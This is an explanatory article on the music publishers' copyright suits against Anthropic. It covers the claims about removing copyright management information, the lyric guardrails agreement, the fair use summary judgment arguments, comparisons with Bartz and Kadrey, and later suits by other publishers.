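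Judge Lee found that paragraphs 147 to 153 of the original complaint, which set out this count, did not support both kinds of knowledge for either prohibition. On training, the publishers had not alleged specific facts showing that Anthropic intentionally removed copyright management information (CMI). *Judge Dismisses AI Infringement Claims In Music Lyric Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that their allegations about removal were contradictory. On output, she accepted that Claude left out the CMI, but the publishers had alleged no specific facts showing that Anthropic knew this would help or hide infringement.

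The amended complaint was much more concrete. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's co-founders had compared two programs for extracting the main text from a web page, called jusText and Newspaper. They said that on a page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, jusText kept all three and Newspaper removed them, and that Anthropic considered this "a significant improvement" and chose Newspaper. They also alleged that some of the co-founders knew language models memorise and repeat a great deal of their training data, and therefore knew Claude would repeat the copyright notices unless Anthropic removed them.

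In its second motion, Anthropic no longer disputed that the publishers had adequately alleged the first kind of knowledge. It argued that its choice of Newspaper showed at most that it wanted to remove CMI, not why. It cited *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which another judge had dismissed a similar claim by authors. Judge Lee found *Tremblay* different because those authors had offered only bare conclusions, and because that judge was asking whether OpenAI had helped its users to infringe, whereas the publishers alleged that Anthropic had concealed its own infringement. She followed *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a judge had allowed authors to pursue a claim that Meta stripped CMI to hide its copying. The same facts about Newspaper and memorisation were enough for the claim over Claude's output to proceed.

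That was enough for a complaint, but proving it will be harder. Developers have an innocent reason to remove footers from training data, because footers are repetitive and teach a model little about language. The publishers will need evidence that Anthropic understood that training Claude without copyright notices would also make it less likely to reveal where its words came from. They may also have to show that the pages Anthropic used originally had CMI. Licensed lyrics sites often have to credit the songwriters, but a fan who types out "Born to Be Wild" on a blog might not mention Bonfire.

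Anthropic now argues that the publishers have not shown any removal of CMI. It is unclear what counts as removal in the output, because Claude generates a lyric one token at a time and the words have no credit attached to remove. The publishers can answer that the credit is missing because Anthropic removed it earlier, but then their claim about output depends heavily on proving their claim about training.

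Anthropic gained support on 16 September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub*. The court upheld the dismissal of claims by programmers who had accused the makers of an AI coding tool of removing CMI from the programmers' code. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day and offered to file a further brief on it. The programmers had appealed over whether section 1202(b) covers copies that are not identical to the original. A requirement of identical copies would hurt the publishers less than the programmers, since the publishers have examples of Claude reproducing whole songs almost word for word, but it would make their examples of altered and partial lyrics much harder to use.

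The publishers moved for summary judgment only on direct infringement. Judge Lee can therefore end Count IV by granting Anthropic's motion, but if she denies it, the publishers will still have to prove the claim at trial.

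## The injunction request and the fair use dispute

On 16 November 2023, the publishers moved for a preliminary injunction to stop Claude from giving out their lyrics and to stop Anthropic from training new models on them. The two sides later reached an agreement about Claude's output, and in March 2025 Judge Lee refused to restrict training. She did not decide whether training on lyrics is fair use, which has since become the main question in the case.

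### The guardrails agreement

Judge Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. It requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails intended to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Anthropic must also put comparable guardrails on future models, and it may not change the guardrails in ways that make them materially less effective. If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing, Anthropic must investigate and respond.

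Anthropic's promise to maintain a filter gave the publishers much of what they had asked for on Claude's output, but Anthropic did not guarantee that the filter would block every lyric. Anthropic gave up little, since it said it already had guardrails, and it admitted no infringement. The publishers could still seek damages for lyrics that Claude had produced.

### Why Judge Lee refused to restrict training

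The remaining request would have barred Anthropic from using lyrics to songs "owned or controlled by Publishers for future training", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. Judge Lee denied the request on 25 March 2025.

The judge thought the requested injunction might be too broad because it could cover works that the publishers had not shown they owned or controlled. Her main reason for denying it was that they had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. Sookman (2025) explains in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* that the publishers did not rely on harm from Claude's output at this stage, so they had to show that training itself was hurting them.

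The publishers argued that losing control of their works damaged their reputation, but Judge Lee found that their evidence did not establish this. Training happens out of public view, so it seems unlikely to change what anyone thinks of a song or its publisher unless Claude reproduces the lyrics.

The publishers also argued that Anthropic was undermining the market for licences to train AI on lyrics. Judge Lee replied that they were asking her to define that market while fair use was still unsettled, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). If training is fair use, an AI company needs no licence and the publishers have lost no fees they were owed. If it isn't, a court can calculate damages from the fees that other AI companies pay. The publishers' licensing deals therefore made it harder for them to argue that money could not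 repair the harm.

### The summary judgment papers

The publishers asked for summary judgment on direct infringement and fair use on 23 March 2026. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, the publishers replied on 17 August, and Anthropic replied on 8 September. Both sides filed public versions on 22 September (dockets 808, 842, 876 and 848).

The motions concern the 499 songs listed in the publishers' amended complaint of April 2025, one fewer than in the original Exhibit A. The publishers use the new number in their motion without explaining the difference. The change lowers the maximum award for infringement by $150,000, to $74.85 million.

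Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on its market. Judges weigh them together, and the defendant has the burden of proof.

### What Anthropic used the lyrics for

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning roughly that it serves a different purpose from the original. Both sides rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the shared commercial purpose weighed against fair use, even though Warhol had given the picture a new look and arguably a new meaning.

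Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs argued that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for lyrics, as licensed lyrics sites do. They also argued that Claude competes with songwriters when it writes new lyrics. For example, an advertiser could get a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter whose work Claude had learned from. They said Claude's other abilities were irrelevant because no evidence showed that training on their lyrics had helped it write computer code or interpret radiology images.

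In its motion, quoted by PYMNTS, Anthropic says it used the lyrics to "help Claude understand human language". *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company compared this with the way people absorb the themes of what they read. In its September reply, Anthropic added that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). It had said in 2024 that lyrics were only a by-product of collecting that text. Anthropic also said that reproducing lyrics could not have been its purpose in training Claude, since lyrics are free online and its guardrails block them.

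That is a persuasive account of why Anthropic collected web text in bulk. It is less persuasive about the finetuning dataset in which, according to the publishers, Anthropic's reviewers preferred accurate lyrics, because companies collect that sort of data deliberately.

The fair use dispute depends heavily on whether training and output are one use or two. Anthropic argues that *Warhol* requires a separate analysis of each, and that the publishers have wrongly merged them. The publishers also cite *Warhol*'s focus on the specific use, but they take that use to be Anthropic's use of their lyrics, not its use of text in general. If Judge Lee separates training from output, Anthropic can defend training as a way to learn language even if some of Claude's answers infringe. If she considers them together, those answers become evidence of the purpose of the training.

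### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

The publishers tried to use the by-product argument against Anthropic. Under *Warhol*, a commercial user who copies a work for the same or a very similar purpose needs some other justification for copying. A parody has one because it must borrow from a song to make fun of it. PayAuthors reports that the publishers replied that Anthropic has no such justification, because Anthropic itself says it has no particular need for their lyrics.

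The publishers' argument that Claude would work without their lyrics is strongest if Judge Lee first decides that they and Anthropic share a purpose, because Anthropic needs less justification for using the lyrics if training serves a very different purpose. Almost any copyright owner could make the same argument about their own text, yet Anthropic couldn't build Claude if it left out everyone's.

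It is harder to answer the publishers' practical point that Anthropic could leave lyrics out or pay for them if they don't matter to Claude. Anthropic's 2024 argument about rap lyrics gives a reason to include them, but it makes lyrics sound more useful than a by-product.

### The nature of lyrics and the amount copied

The second factor favours the publishers because copyright protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing. They cited *Leadsinger v. BMG* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics at "the core of copyright protection".

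On the third fair use factor, the amount copied, the publishers say Anthropic used all or nearly all of each work. Anthropic's point that lyrics were a tiny part of its training corpus doesn't rebut this, because courts compare the amount copied with the original song, not the rest of the corpus. A court may still accept copying a whole work if a transformative purpose reasonably requires it.

### The effect on the market

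The publishers claim market harm from copied lyrics, from new lyrics that Claude writes, and from training without a licence. They say they need to show only that their market would suffer if conduct like Anthropic's became widespread, not that Claude has already cost them sales.

To show harm from copied lyrics, the publishers point to licensed services that Claude could replace, including LyricFind, Musixmatch, Spotify and Apple Music. They also license lyrics for karaoke products, remixes and greeting cards. Anthropic responds with an expert's analysis that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. The analysis supports Anthropic's position on harm so far, but it can't fully rebut a claim about what would happen if every AI company let its chatbot give out lyrics.

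Market dilution is a different kind of harm, in which AI-written works compete with human ones even if no individual AI work copies anything. The publishers give the example of streaming services, which divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each song's share of plays. If songs with AI-written lyrics took 5 per cent of the plays, the owners of all other songs would divide 95 per cent of the pool instead of all of it. The publishers say that AI-generated songs are already flooding streaming services and reaching the charts.

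Anthropic's best evidence against dilution comes from Universal Music Group (UMG), the parent of six of the plaintiffs. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, UMG told investors it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors. UMG had reasons to reassure its shareholders, and the remark doesn't rule out future harm, but it is still awkward for the publishers, who told the judge that dilution is a serious threat.

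Dilution is also difficult to attribute to Claude. Claude can write the lyrics, but a person or another program has to supply the tune, the voice and the recording before a song can earn a share of the royalties. Evidence that AI songs are popular doesn't show how many of them have lyrics by Claude.

The third alleged harm is to the market for training licences. The publishers have licensed songs to Udio and Klay Vision, among others, for training, and say that AI companies will stop paying if Anthropic can copy for free. Anthropic replies that the publishers have no right to that market. The dispute is partly circular, because a copyright owner can claim lost licence fees only for uses that need a licence.

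Several organisations filed briefs supporting each side. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild backed the publishers in a joint brief that stressed licensing deals, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). Music organisations led by the Recording Industry Association of America also backed the publishers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists Anthropic's supporters, which include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, technology trade groups and a group of copyright law professors that the site's author joined.

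### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two other judges in the same federal court had already ruled on whether training AI models on books was fair use. Neither decision binds Judge Lee, but both sides use them.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and date | William Alsup, 23 June 2025 | Vince Chhabria, 25 June 2025 |
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Does competition from AI-written works count as harm? | No | Yes, if the authors prove it |
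| Do lost training fees count as harm? | No | No |
| Infringing output | None alleged | None shown |
| Result | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm |

Both judges accepted that an AI company could copy whole books for training. They disagreed most sharply about dilution. Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing books. Judge Chhabria thought the comparison did not account for scale, because one person using a model can produce countless works in a fraction of the usual time. He wrote that dilution would "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor" in cases like *Kadrey*.

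The publishers are trying to supply the evidence that Judge Chhabria found missing, but part of his reasoning may hurt them. He thought AI-written books would probably take few sales from famous authors, whose readers look for them by name, and would do more damage to newcomers. Many of the 499 songs are hits. Someone who wants to hear "Sweet Home Alabama" is unlikely to accept a new song by Claude instead, although its publisher would still lose royalties if AI-written songs diluted the shared streaming pool.

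The publishers say their case differs mainly because Claude reproduced their lyrics. Judge Alsup had written that if users had received infringing copies, "this would be a different case", and Judge Chhabria had said that market harm would be easier to find if a model could reproduce books. The difference is real, and it helps the publishers most with their claim over Claude's output. It helps their claim over training only if Judge Lee accepts that the output shows the purpose of the training.

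They also argue that both judges misapplied *Warhol* by considering training on text in general and giving too little weight to profit. They prefer *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which a Delaware judge rejected the fair use defense of a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. But Ross's tool did not generate text and competed directly with the copied product, whereas Claude has many uses unrelated to songs.

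### The October 2026 hearings

Judge Lee was due to hear the motions on 15 July 2026. In April she paused all the music publishers' cases for 90 days and moved the hearing to 21 October (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days*, 2026).

At that hearing she asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim that demand for their songs was under threat. Their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That figure is evidence that people use Claude to write lyrics, but it doesn't measure how many of the lyrics ended up in released songs or replaced a songwriter's work. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, said the publishers had identified no specific market harm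 from Claude or any other large language model.

Judge Lee also suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, and she asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The publishers treat mash-ups as unlicensed commercial remixes. If she rejects that view, they could still win on the exact lyrics, where their argument against fair use is stronger. They cited *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that copying about 300 words from a 200,000-word manuscript was not fair use.

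She was more critical of Anthropic at a second hearing on 30 October. Law360 reported that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and described the unclear categories of output as an "overarching concern". Neither hearing is a reliable guide to the result, since judges often test arguments they later accept. No ruling had appeared by early December.

### The publishers' second suit

On 28 January 2026, Concord, Universal and other publishers sued Anthropic again, this time also naming Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann as defendants. The suit alleges that Anthropic copied 20,517 works in training and in Claude's output. At $150,000 a work, damages for infringement could reach about $3.08 billion.

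The second suit also adds a piracy claim over 714 works. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), the publishers allege that the defendants downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and that some contained the publishers' lyrics and sheet music. They allege that Mann personally took part and that Amodei authorised it. They also accuse the defendants of distributing the works, because the defendants allegedly used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others.

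The publishers say they learned about this only in July 2025, from rulings in *Bartz*. They tried to add a claim about it to the first case, but Judge Lee refused that October because they had not investigated diligently enough, according to Miller's *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (2025).

The piracy claim could succeed even if training on lyrics is fair use. Judge Alsup approved of training on books but held that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", as quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

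On 4 November 2026 the court dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in the second suit but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had asked for only a partial dismissal, so the ruling probably did not end the suit.

### Sony and Warner

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic, Amodei and Mann on 28 August 2026 over what they say are tens of thousands of songs. Music Business Worldwide pointed out in *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* that the publishing arms of all three major music companies were now suing Anthropic. BMG had sued in March over 493 compositions, and Round Hill Music had sued on 17 August.

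Sony and Warner make claims similar to the 2023 claims for direct infringement and removal of copyright management information, and they also accuse the defendants of piracy. They accuse Amodei and Mann of contributing to the alleged piracy, but they don't try to hold Anthropic liable for infringement by Claude's users. They filed five months after *Cox* made that kind of claim harder to win.

The publishers also allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from the licensed services Musixmatch and LyricFind. Proving this could help them show that the copied pages had songwriters' credits to remove, which is a difficulty in their 2023 claim over copyright management information (CMI).
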